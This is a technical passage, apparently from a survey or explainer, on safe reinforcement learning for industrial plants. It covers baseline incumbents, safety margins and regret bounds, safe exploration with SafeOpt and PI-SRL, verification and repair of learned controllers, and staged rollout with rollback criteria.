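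In simulations with five states, five actions and three steps per episode, both algorithms reached the best policy without falling below the floor. An unconstrained learner also reached it but fell below the floor in early episodes. A stricter floor delayed learning. The incumbent in these tests chose its actions at random, favoring the better ones, so it produced evidence about alternatives even before the learner took over. An incumbent with fixed rules rarely produces such evidence.

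### Optimism about reward, pessimism about safety cost

A floor on reward doesn't protect equipment if a policy can get more reward by taking greater risks. The second problem therefore puts a separate limit D on the expected safety cost of each episode. The learner starts from an incumbent whose expected cost is known to be below D, because without a known safe policy it could not guarantee that even its first episode would be safe.

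Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2022), in *DOPE*, combine optimism about reward with pessimism about safety cost. Before each episode, their algorithm does the following:

1. It estimates the rewards, safety costs and transition probabilities from the data so far, with a margin of error for each. The margins shrink roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of times the learner has tried an action in a state.
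2. It adds a bonus to the estimated reward of actions it has rarely tried, which encourages the learner to try them.
3. It adds a penalty to the estimated safety cost of the same actions, large enough to cover the errors in the cost estimates and the transition probabilities.
4. It chooses the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is within D. At this step it also assumes the most favorable transition probabilities that fit the data.

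The optimism directs the learner towards actions that might be valuable. If an action is disappointing, the new data reduce its bonus and the learner tries others. The favorable transition probabilities could make a dangerous policy look safe, but the penalty in step 3 is large enough to prevent this with high probability.

At first, the margins of error may be so wide that no policy passes step 4. The algorithm then runs the incumbent until the uncertainty about the incumbent's cost is smaller than its safety margin. Suppose the limit is one minute of warm water a day and the uncertainty after n days is 3/√n minutes. Halving the safety margin then quadruples the wait. An incumbent with a margin of 0.6 minutes needs 25 days, one with a margin of 0.3 needs 100, and one with a margin of 0.1 needs 900.

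### Why a small safety margin slows learning

The incumbent's margin also determines how often the learner can try a policy that might exceed the limit. Suppose the data suggest that a new policy averages 0.7 warm minutes a day, but the average could be as high as 1.2. The plant can still run it on a random share of days if the incumbent has few enough warm minutes on the other days to make up for the excess. If the incumbent's margin is d and the new policy might exceed the limit by e, which is 0.2 here, the largest permitted share is d/(d + e).

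| Incumbent's average (minutes) | Safety margin (minutes) | Largest share of trial days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 75% |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 33% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 5% |

With four times as much data, the uncertainty would fall from 0.5 to 0.25 minutes. If the estimate stayed at 0.7, its upper limit would be 0.95, and the policy could run every day.

A completely untested policy is much harder to try because it could, in principle, leave the water warm for all 1,440 minutes of the day. Even with a margin of 0.6, the plant could try it on only about one day in 2,400, or once every six and a half years. If a reliable fallback limited a bad day to ten warm minutes, the plant could try it on one day in 16. The fallback lets the plant explore about 150 times as often without changing the incumbent's margin.

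Bura and colleagues' regret bound after K episodes is of order SH³√(AK)/d, where d is the safety margin. Halving the margin doubles the bound, so the learner needs four times as many episodes to guarantee the same average regret per episode.

Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism*, reduce the bound by a factor of √H, but it is still proportional to 1/d. If the margin is a fixed share of the episode length, their bound is within a factor of about √S of the known minimum for unconstrained learning, or about five with 25 states. They also found that one of the original method's penalties could grow as data accumulated, although the proof requires that it never grow. A slightly larger penalty fixes this small flaw.

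The safety margin multiplies the √K term, whereas the reward floor only adds a fixed term. This is because the best policy earns κ + Δ more than the reward floor, so a learner that approaches it moves away from the floor and no longer needs the incumbent. But the best safe policy may lie exactly at the limit on safety cost, for instance because warmer water saves energy. The learner then has to hold back from that policy for as long as it is uncertain about the safety cost.

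Bura and colleagues tested DOPE in small simulations. In one, a media player chose between a fast and a slow connection. It had to avoid emptying its buffer while using the fast connection for at most half of the steps on average. DOPE never broke the limit and had much lower regret than an earlier safe algorithm, which kept running the incumbent for long periods. An algorithm without safe exploration learned fastest but broke the limit. The incumbents in the main tests reached only 20% of the safety limit, so these results are weak evidence of how DOPE would perform on a plant that already runs close to its limit.

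### Learning a safer policy first

When an incumbent has a small margin, other policies for the same plant may have much larger ones. Zuo and Stradi (2026) show in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* how a learner can find one of these policies and explore from there. They write d for the incumbent's known margin and ρ for the largest margin any policy could achieve, so d ≤ ρ. If there are several limits, a policy's margin is the smallest one it has across them.

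Zuo and Stradi study a setting where rewards can change arbitrarily between episodes, as electricity prices might, while safety costs follow a fixed but unknown distribution. Regret compares the learner's total reward with that of the best single safe policy for the whole period. An earlier algorithm for this setting chooses at random between the learner's policy and the incumbent in each episode, as in the warm-water example. Its regret was proven to be at most of order √T/d² when the margin d is small. Zuo and Stradi improve this bound to √T/d by analyzing the same algorithm more carefully. The old proof counted a doubtful policy's possible violation in full, although the algorithm ran that policy only part of the time.

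Their new algorithm, MA-OPS, begins by searching for margin and ignores reward:

1. It makes an optimistic estimate of the largest possible margin and finds the policy that would achieve it.
2. It makes a pessimistic estimate of the margin that this policy really has.
3. If the incumbent's margin is at least half of the optimistic estimate, the search ends and the incumbent stays as the safe policy. If the new policy's pessimistic margin is at least half of it, the new policy takes over that role.
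4. Otherwise, it runs the new policy as often as the incumbent's margin permits, updates its estimates with the results and searches again.

The policy that comes out of the search has a margin of at least ρ/2, with high probability. The algorithm then uses it as the safe partner while it learns to raise reward. The limits on expected cost hold in every episode of both phases, also with high probability. Leaving out the size of the problem and logarithms, the total regret is of order

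√T/ρ + 1/(dρ).

With d = 0.01, ρ = 0.1 and a million episodes, √T/d is 100,000. The new bound is 10,000 + 1,000, about a ninth as large. The incumbent's small margin now affects only the bound's term for the search, which doesn't grow with the number of episodes. If the incumbent already has the largest possible margin, the search doesn't help.

Zuo and Stradi prove that, in general, no algorithm with the same safety guarantee can do better by more than constant and logarithmic factors. Their lower bound has the same two terms and holds when d ≤ ρ ≤ 1/8 and there are at least 1/(dρ) episodes.

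The first term comes from a rewarding action whose safety cost is either exactly at the limit or about 1/√T above it. T episodes are too few to tell these cases apart reliably, so a safe learner has to allow for the worse one. To offset an excess of 1/√T with actions that have a margin of at most ρ, the learner has to use those actions for about 1/(ρ√T) of every episode, which adds up to about √T/ρ over T episodes.

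The second term comes from a case with two rewarding actions, one with a large margin and one that breaks the limit. Until the learner has enough data to tell them apart, the incumbent's margin lets it try them in only about d/ρ of episodes, and each trial gives information of order ρ². The learner therefore gains information of order dρ per episode and needs about 1/(dρ) episodes. With the figures above, it could experiment in about 10% of episodes and would need around 1,000 episodes in total.

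These are mathematical results, and the main paper reports no experiments. They also don't guarantee that the safer policy runs the plant well. A policy that overcools the building all day might have the largest margin, which would make it useful for exploration even though nobody would want to use it for routine operation.

### Choosing an incumbent to start from

An incumbent that earns little reward but stays well within the safety limit can be a better starting point than an efficient one that runs at the limit. Suppose the best safe policy earns a reward of 1 a day, and the learner needs 100 trial days with a policy that might exceed the safety limit by 0.6. The table compares two incumbents.

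| | Cautious incumbent | Efficient incumbent |
|---|---|---|
| Reward per day | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Safety margin | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Days needed for 100 trials | 200 | 700 |
| Days run by the incumbent | 100 | 600 |
| Reward forgone on those days | 20 | 30 |

The cautious incumbent loses four times as much reward per day as the efficient one, but with it the learner finishes 500 days sooner and loses less in total. Each trial requires e/d days of running the incumbent, and each of those days loses Δ, so the incumbent with the smaller Δ/d is the better start. The ratio is 0.33 for the cautious incumbent and 0.5 for the efficient one. If the efficient incumbent earned 0.98 instead of 0.95, its ratio would fall to 0.2 and it would be the better start, although the trials would still take 700 days.

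In simulations by Bura and colleagues, less cautious incumbents led to slightly lower regret, which seems to contradict this lesson. But each of their incumbents was the best possible policy for its level of safety cost. Among such policies, the shortfall in reward shrinks at least as fast as the margin, so Δ/d doesn't rise as the incumbent becomes less cautious. Real incumbents are seldom so well optimized. Two plants' rules may waste the same amount of energy even though one plant runs close to a limit and the other keeps a wide margin.

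Engineers can also create margin before learning starts. For example, setting the chilled water half a degree colder during the learning period would use more energy each day but might allow many more trials. The colder setting is worth using if it reduces Δ/d.

The learning agent can use only the margin that engineers can demonstrate. If an incumbent averages 0.4 warm minutes but engineers can show from its records only that it averages less than 0.9, the usable margin is 0.1. Analyzing more of the existing records may therefore speed up exploration without any change to the plant.

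*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) extends its method to start from a safe policy whose costs nobody has measured, for example a cautious, rule-based driving controller. The algorithm first estimates those costs cautiously while still keeping every episode within the limits. If no safe policy is known, the method guarantees only that the total amount of violation stays below a fixed bound. One version also explores before anyone has decided how to weigh competing goals, such as energy and comfort, and then calculates a safe policy for any chosen balance without further trials.

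### From small tables to physical plants

All the regret bounds above for problems with changing states assume finitely many states and actions. Even when there are few of both, the guaranteed times are far too long to use as a schedule. Consider a plant with 25 states, four actions and 24 hourly steps a day, where each hour's reward and safety cost are between 0 and 1. Suppose the incumbent earns 12 a day, which is 1.2 less than the best policy, and the owner tolerates a loss of 1.2. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Yang and colleagues' simpler algorithm would run the incumbent for 480,000 days, or about 1,300 years, before its first trial. With a safety margin of 2.4, DOPE's opening phase would last 144 million days.

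Real learning can be much faster than these worst cases, so the formulas are more useful for showing what helps, such as a larger safety margin, a larger tolerated loss or a smaller problem. A plant with 50 continuous measurements has no finite table of states. The proofs do not apply as they stand if a neural network replaces the table, because their margins of error come from counting visits to each state.

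The plant also has to stay the same. If scale builds up on a heat exchanger, old data understate the current safety cost, and the pessimistic estimate may no longer be pessimistic enough. Weather causes a similar problem for the reward floor, because the calculation treats V(π_b) as a known constant even though the incumbent uses more energy on hot days. A fixed floor could block every trial in summer and allow overly risky ones in spring, so engineers would need to estimate what the incumbent would have earned in the same weather.

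The safety limits in these theories apply to expected cost, so they still allow a rare disaster. Li, Shu and colleagues' method can also limit the cost at individual steps within an episode, but that limit still applies to an average over possible runs. If a single bad run could destroy the equipment, a fallback or safety filter has to check every action, and the learner can use limits on expected cost only for the milder costs that remain.

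## Getting past what the incumbent can keep safe

A learner that stays within its safety limits can stop improving before it finds the best safe settings. Most safe exploration methods start from settings known to be safe and move outward in small steps. If better settings lie beyond a stretch of unsafe ones, the learner never reaches them, however much data it collects.

### How SafeOpt widens the safe region

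Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, introduced SafeOpt, a method that tunes a system's settings by trying them on the system itself. It uses a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that assumes similar settings give similar results. For each untested setting, the model gives an estimate and a margin of error. SafeOpt starts from at least one setting known to be safe and repeats four steps:

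1. It lists the settings that the data so far show to be safe with high probability.
2. Among these, it marks the settings that could still turn out to be the best.
3. It also marks the settings at the edge whose results could show that further settings are safe.
4. It tries the marked setting with the largest margin of error and updates the model.

Sui and colleagues treated safety as a minimum level of performance. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) separated safety from performance, because a robot controller with high gains may track its target closely and still overshoot a physical limit.

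The search can expand only as far as one result says something about its neighbors. Let g(x) be the safety margin at setting x, so that x is safe if g(x) ≥ 0. Suppose g changes by at most L per unit of x, and δ is the error that remains after measuring. A safe setting x′ then shows that x is safe too if

g(x′) − δ − L·|x − x′| ≥ 0.

*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) gives a more general form of this rule. The *safely reachable set* is the result of applying the rule to the starting settings, then to the enlarged set, and so on until nothing more is added. SafeOpt guarantees that, with high probability, it tries only safe settings and ends close to the best setting in that set. Berkenkamp and colleagues state that finding the best safe setting overall isn't generally possible under these safety requirements.

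The same limit applies when a learner explores states instead of settings. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) also requires that the learner be able to reach each new state safely and return from it, so the learner cannot visit a safe state at the end of a one-way path.

### Two safe intervals with a gap between them

Suppose the fan on a cooling tower resonates with its frame at about 60% speed. Let g be the permitted vibration minus the actual vibration, in mm/s. g is 2 at speeds up to 45%, falls by 0.2 per percentage point to −1 at 60%, rises at the same rate to 2 at 75%, and stays there. The fan can therefore run safely from its minimum of 20% up to 55%, and from 65% to 100%.

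The incumbent runs the fan at 40%, and the plant uses 100 units of energy a day. A faster fan would make the condenser water colder, which would reduce the chillers' energy use. At 54% the plant would use 88 units, and at 80%, the best safe speed, it would use 85. With L = 0.2 and δ = 0.2, the search moves upward as follows.

| Speed tested | Margin (mm/s) | Distance shown to be safe | Highest speed shown to be safe |
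|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.0 | 9 points | 49% |
| 49% | 1.2 | 5 points | 54% |
| 54% | 0.2 | 0 points | 54% |

The search ends at 54% and 88 units. More measurements could cut δ from 0.2 to 0.02, but the search would then reach only 54.9%. It also can't cross the unsafe gap to 66%, because any test on the left of the gap that showed 66% to be safe would also have to show 60% to be safe, and 60% is unsafe.

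If engineers doubled L to 0.4 out of caution, the search would take more steps but approach the same 54%. If the fan also had settings only every five points, the search would never leave 40%, because the first test would show only a change of up to 4.5 points to be safe. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), which concerns mobile networks, similarly warns that a poor starting set and cautious search settings can keep the search inside the region already known.

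Engineers rarely know the constant L. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) relies on the statistical model's margins of error instead of L. According to *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, working without L means giving up guarantees about exploration.

Separated safe regions are a known problem in practice. *BOATS* (2024), which uses SafeOpt to control heat-driven sound oscillations, notes that the search may miss any safe region that doesn't contain a starting point. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that whole policies can be separated in the same way. However, a gap in one setting may disappear when a second setting can change too. If an adjustable damper could remove the resonance by stiffening the fan's mount, the search could go around the gap by adjusting the damper first.

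### PI-SRL and the price of a shorter route

PI-SRL, García and Fernández's method, also moves outward from a safe baseline controller, but without a certificate. It first stores example states with the baseline's action in each. A new state counts as known if it is no farther from a stored state than the average distance between successive states when the baseline runs.

In a known state, the learner takes the stored action plus random noise, whose standard deviation σ sets the level of risk. In an unknown state, the baseline takes over until the system returns to a known state. The learner updates its memory only after episodes whose reward is within 5% of the best so far. It replaces a stored action only if the new one did better than expected, and when the memory is full, it drops the examples it uses least.

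García and Fernández tested PI-SRL on four simulated tasks: parking a car, balancing a pole on a cart, hovering a helicopter in wind and managing a company against five competitors. In the parking task, the car had to get around an obstacle to reach a garage. The baseline took the longer route, around the upper side of the obstacle, and earned a reward of 4.75 per trial.

With σ = 0.0009, the car had no collisions but hardly improved on the baseline. With σ = 0.09, it earned an average reward of about 6.1 per trial over 500 trials and had 79 collisions. With σ = 0.9, it had more collisions and earned less reward.

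The extra reward at σ = 0.09 came partly from a different route. After 50 trials the car was passing closer to the obstacle on the upper side. By trial 100 it had found a shorter path along the lower side, and by trial 200 it had dropped the old route from memory. A search in small certified steps can miss this kind of change. García and Fernández describe the new path as safe, but the car collided in about 16% of trials while learning. The results don't show whether it could have found the new route without colliding.

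In the helicopter task, the learner closed about two-thirds of the reward gap between the baseline and a near-optimal policy without crashing, probably because the baseline kept the helicopter far from its limits. The baseline averaged about −78,000 per episode, and the near-optimal policy about −14,000. With σ = 0.0009, the learner averaged about −36,000 over ten runs of 5,000 episodes each, with no crashes. With σ = 0.009, it averaged about −15,000 but sometimes crashed.

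On the pole task, learning made the system safer. At a high risk setting, it failed 126 times in the first 4,000 trials and 117 times in the next 8,000, so the failure rate more than halved. The learner had moved toward the center of the track, where reward was higher and the limits were further away. In the company task, the highest useful setting earned the most, with few bankruptcies. Imitation lowered reward in this task too. Before any exploration, the copied policy made €4.02 million per episode, compared with the baseline's €5.24 million.

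To choose σ, García and Fernández suggest starting with a very low value and raising it until the policy is good enough or the damage is too high. That works in a simulator, but finding the limit this way on real equipment means breaking something. The best value also differed widely between tasks because their actions have different scales, so engineers can't reuse one system's value on another.

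The baseline isn't guaranteed to help in unknown states. The method assumes that the baseline is safer there than random actions, but that doesn't show that it can recover. In one test, García and Fernández tripled the noise in the car's steering without adding any exploration, and the copied policy, which had been free of collisions, hit the wall repeatedly. The quality of the starting policy also mattered. Starting from a helicopter policy that crashed occasionally still led to a near-optimal one, but starting from one that crashed in nearly every episode left the learner stuck at a poor level.

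### Finding out why the learner has stopped improving

A learner may plateau because it is close to the best safe policy, because it has too little authority over the plant, because the safety certificate is too conservative, or because a gap separates its policy from a better one. More training does not help in any of these cases, and each requires different work.

Engineers with a simulator can remove the restrictions one at a time and search for the best policy after each change. They could do this, for example, if four plants had all stopped at 88 units a day.

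| Restrictions left in the simulated search | Near-optimal | Too little authority | Cautious certificate | Separated region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The learner's authority and certificate | 88 | 88 | 88 | 88 |
| The certificate only | 88 | 85 | 88 | 88 |
| The real safety limits, moving only through safe settings | 88 | 85 | 85 | 88 |
| The real safety limits, starting anywhere | 88 | 85 | 85 | 85 |

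The first row where energy use falls shows the cause. If the search in the first row finds a policy that uses 86, the learner has not learned the best policy available to it, and engineers should try more training or a different algorithm. Causes can also combine. Wider authority may not help until the certificate is loosened, so it is worth changing both together before ruling either out.

Records from the live plant can support the diagnosis. A correction that stays at its cap for hours suggests that the learner has too little authority. Frequent rejections of actions that another controller could have recovered from suggest that the certificate is too conservative. If the learner's reward is close to the perfect-foresight ceiling, that is good evidence that little is left to gain.

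A search can stop at an edge because the gap beyond it is real or because the certificate is cautious, and the two are easy to confuse. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* subtracts an allowance for uncertainty from its cost limit, and shows that a smaller allowance can merge regions that looked separate. Suppose the fan's margin never fell below 0.1 mm/s, so that every speed was safe. With an allowance of δ = 0.2, the search would still stop at 54%. With δ = 0.05, it could cross in steps of at least a quarter of a point, which would take about 44 tests. Engineers can tell the two cases apart by repeating the search with smaller and smaller allowances. If the regions are still separate when the allowance is zero, the gap is real, at least in the model.

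The simulator is least reliable at settings where nobody has run the plant. Its results are a good reason to investigate the 80% setting, but they don't show that it is safe.

### Crossing the gap

Improving the model is often the easiest remedy, because it needs no risky tests. A better model can shrink δ and L, and it can show that engineers set a limit for a machine they have since replaced. But if the gap is real, a better model only locates its boundaries more accurately.

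A second incumbent gives the search another place to start. If a similar plant already runs its fan at 80%, the search can expand from both 40% and 80%, and it will find the setting that uses 85 units. The second starting point needs its own evidence of safety, because another plant's frame may resonate at 78% instead of 60%. As with changing gains, switching between the two controllers may require a minimum waiting time. Jäger and colleagues describe the alternative of proving that each switch reduces a measure of the system's energy.

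Engineers can also test settings beyond an unsafe range directly, under supervision. A technician could take the fan through the resonant speeds in a few seconds and hold it at 80%, with a vibration sensor set to stop it. *GoSafe* (2021) automates a similar process by trying settings outside the known safe region and switching to a backup controller if the system's state reaches the edge of the region from which recovery is known to be possible. Some experiments end early and have to be repeated once that region has grown. GoSafe finds only the best setting that such experiments can reach, which may not be the best safe one.

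Whether a supervised test is worthwhile depends on what could go wrong. If a unit of energy costs $100, cutting energy use from 88 to 85 units a day saves $300 a day. A test with a 2% chance of causing a $500,000 repair has an expected cost of $10,000, which the savings would cover in about 33 days. This calculation is acceptable if the risk is a broken fan, but not if the failure could injure someone.

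### Proving or repairing the learned controller

The remaining option is to show that the learned controller is safe by itself, so that it no longer has to stay in states where the incumbent could take over safely. In Miller and colleagues' two-position machine, for example, a controller proven to alternate safely could have earned the full reward of 100 instead of zero.

In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) train a controller and prove that it is safe for its first K steps. They begin with a short horizon and lengthen it, keeping a list of starting states from which the controller has broken a limit or nearly done so. If one controller can't be verified for every starting state, they keep it for the states where it can be and train another for the rest.

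Wu and colleagues tested the method on lane following, obstacle avoidance by a car, and three drone tasks. The proofs covered up to ten times as many steps as those for earlier methods. They report that reward stayed high and that the controllers had no violations over whole episodes, which ran well beyond the proven horizon.

The time a K-step proof covers depends on the length of a step. For a controller that acts every five minutes, a 50-step proof covers a little over four hours. After that, the plant needs either a new proof from its current state or a fallback that can recover it. The proof also applies only to a neural-network model of the system.

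Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, start from a finished controller that fails verification. Their method, ReachECO, works on controllers that divide the states into a finite number of cells and take one action in each. A program calculates, step by step, every state the system could reach, with some allowance for error. If it finds a possible violation, it searches for a different action in the cell visited just before. When no action there helps, as when a car is already going too fast to stop, it goes back another step and checks further ahead. It then chooses one action for each cell that needs repair, so that all the repairs are satisfied together, and leaves the other cells unchanged.

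In a cruise-control task, a car had to avoid hitting a slower car ahead. All five learned controllers failed verification, and ReachECO repaired them. Each safety proof holds for all time, from starting states covering about 96% of the region where a collision was avoidable. Average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861, probably because the original controllers lost reward by colliding. The comparison is with unsafe controllers, so it doesn't show how close the repaired ones came to the best safe policy.

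The repair took about 19 seconds and changed about 13% of the controller's behavior when it was given only the definition of a collision. With the exact set of states from which a collision was unavoidable, it took two seconds and changed about 8%. Retraining with verification also produced certified controllers when that set was known, but one version changed 97% of the behavior. A different retraining method ran for 200,000 further steps without using the set. None of its controllers was fully safe in testing, and some lost much of their reward.

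ReachECO also certified three controllers for a docking task until the vehicle had docked. It changed 3,309 cells in the controller with the most unsafe behavior, less than 0.001% of the total. In a task with a simulated car, the original controller had no violations in 1,000 test runs, but ReachECO found a possible violation after three steps. It removed this violation by changing 39 cells, which took 42 seconds. The violation may have been real but rare, since under the 3/n rule, 1,000 runs without a violation are still consistent with a violation rate of up to 0.3%. It may also have come from ReachECO's cautious approximations.

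These tasks have few state variables, and Kresse and colleagues call scaling to larger systems the most important remaining challenge. When the search fails, ReachECO returns no certificate, and the engineers are left with the incumbent controller. A plant with 50 measurements is far larger than any system in these demonstrations, but engineers could verify a smaller part of it, such as the rule that starts and stops chillers.

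They could also replace the neural network with something easier to check. Naug and colleagues train decision trees to imitate learned policies for cooling a supercomputer. An engineer can read and test the branches of a tree, just as they can the incumbent's rules. But the tree is a new controller, so its safety and reward have to be measured again.

### Making the learned policy the new baseline

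A baseline sets the reward that later learners have to match, and it also serves as the fallback. A learned policy can take on the first role while the old controller remains the fallback, and this requires only evidence about reward and ordinary safety. To become the fallback as well, the learned policy needs evidence that it can recover the plant from every state in which it might take control.

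Engineers first freeze the network's weights, the constraints, the software and the list of sensors, then test exactly that combination. A learner that retrains every day, as in the two cooling trials, has no single version to approve. A frozen policy can't adapt as scale builds up, so engineers may want to approve a new version each season. Each version's count of failure-free hours should start from zero, as after a bug fix.

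The evidence should be new as well. If engineers picked the best of 20 candidates on last summer's data, the winner's score on that data will overstate how well it performs. The tests also need to include the states that the new policy reaches.

*Shadow running* comes next. The frozen policy receives live readings and calculates commands while the old controller runs the plant. This exposes missing sensor values, late answers and forbidden commands at no risk. It can't show what the commands would have done, because the plant never follows them. It is also weak evidence about rare errors. A month at 288 decisions a day gives 8,640 decisions. Even if none were faulty and all were independent, the upper bound from the 3/n rule would still be about one faulty command every ten days.

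The policy then gets limited control, for example of one chiller in mild weather, within a narrow range of setpoints and with an operator present. Each extension should wait for results from the previous stage. Results from mild weather give little evidence of how the policy will perform in a heat wave, so control during hot hours needs a separate stage.

Engineers should write the criteria for acceptance and rollback before the trial, when nobody has a result to defend yet. Acceptance could require that the lower confidence limit on the saving exceeds the cost of running the new system, that the system breaks no hard limit, and that the fallback recovers the plant every time it takes over. A single breach of a hard limit should trigger a rollback.

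Less conclusive warning signs need a threshold, and a lower one detects faults sooner but raises more false alarms. For example, a healthy policy might trigger an average of two takeovers a month, and a faulty one six.

| Roll back after | False alarm in a healthy month | Fault caught in its first month |
|---|---|---|
| 5 takeovers | 5% | 71% |
| 6 takeovers | 2% | 55% |

If a rollback costs only a few days of savings, the lower threshold is the better choice.

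The criteria also have to use fixed limits instead of the latest baseline. Suppose each new version is allowed up to 5% more minutes of warm water than the one it replaces. After five promotions, the plant could have 28% more than it started with, although every version passed. Statistical errors accumulate in the same way. If each promotion has a 5% chance of installing a worse policy, the chance of installing at least one in ten promotions is 40%.

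A promoted policy may also slow later exploration. If it saves energy by running closer to a limit, it leaves a smaller safety margin for trials. Engineers can keep the old controller as the safe baseline for exploration even after the new policy takes over routine operation.

### Keeping the old controller fit for use

Rolling back to the old controller works only if that controller still functions. After a year out of service, its constants may no longer fit the equipment, a software update may have broken its connection to a valve, and the operators who understood it may have left. Its certificate may also not cover its new role, since a backup to a learned main function may need a higher assurance level.

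Running the old controller one day in every 14 lets engineers test takeovers regularly, gives operators practice, and provides a continuing comparison that would show if the learned policy's saving shrank. In the invented plant, the learned policy uses 88 units a day instead of 100, so this schedule gives up an average of 0.86 of the 12 units saved each day, or 7%. Engineers still need to test takeovers from difficult states separately, because scheduled handovers usually happen in calm conditions.

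Engineers can stop using the old controller as a fallback once there is evidence that another controller can recover from every state the old one covered. Until then, it may be better to keep both. If the learned policy has also been proven to recover from a region of states, a monitor can combine that region with the old controller's, and the next learner can explore a larger region than the old controller alone could have kept safe.
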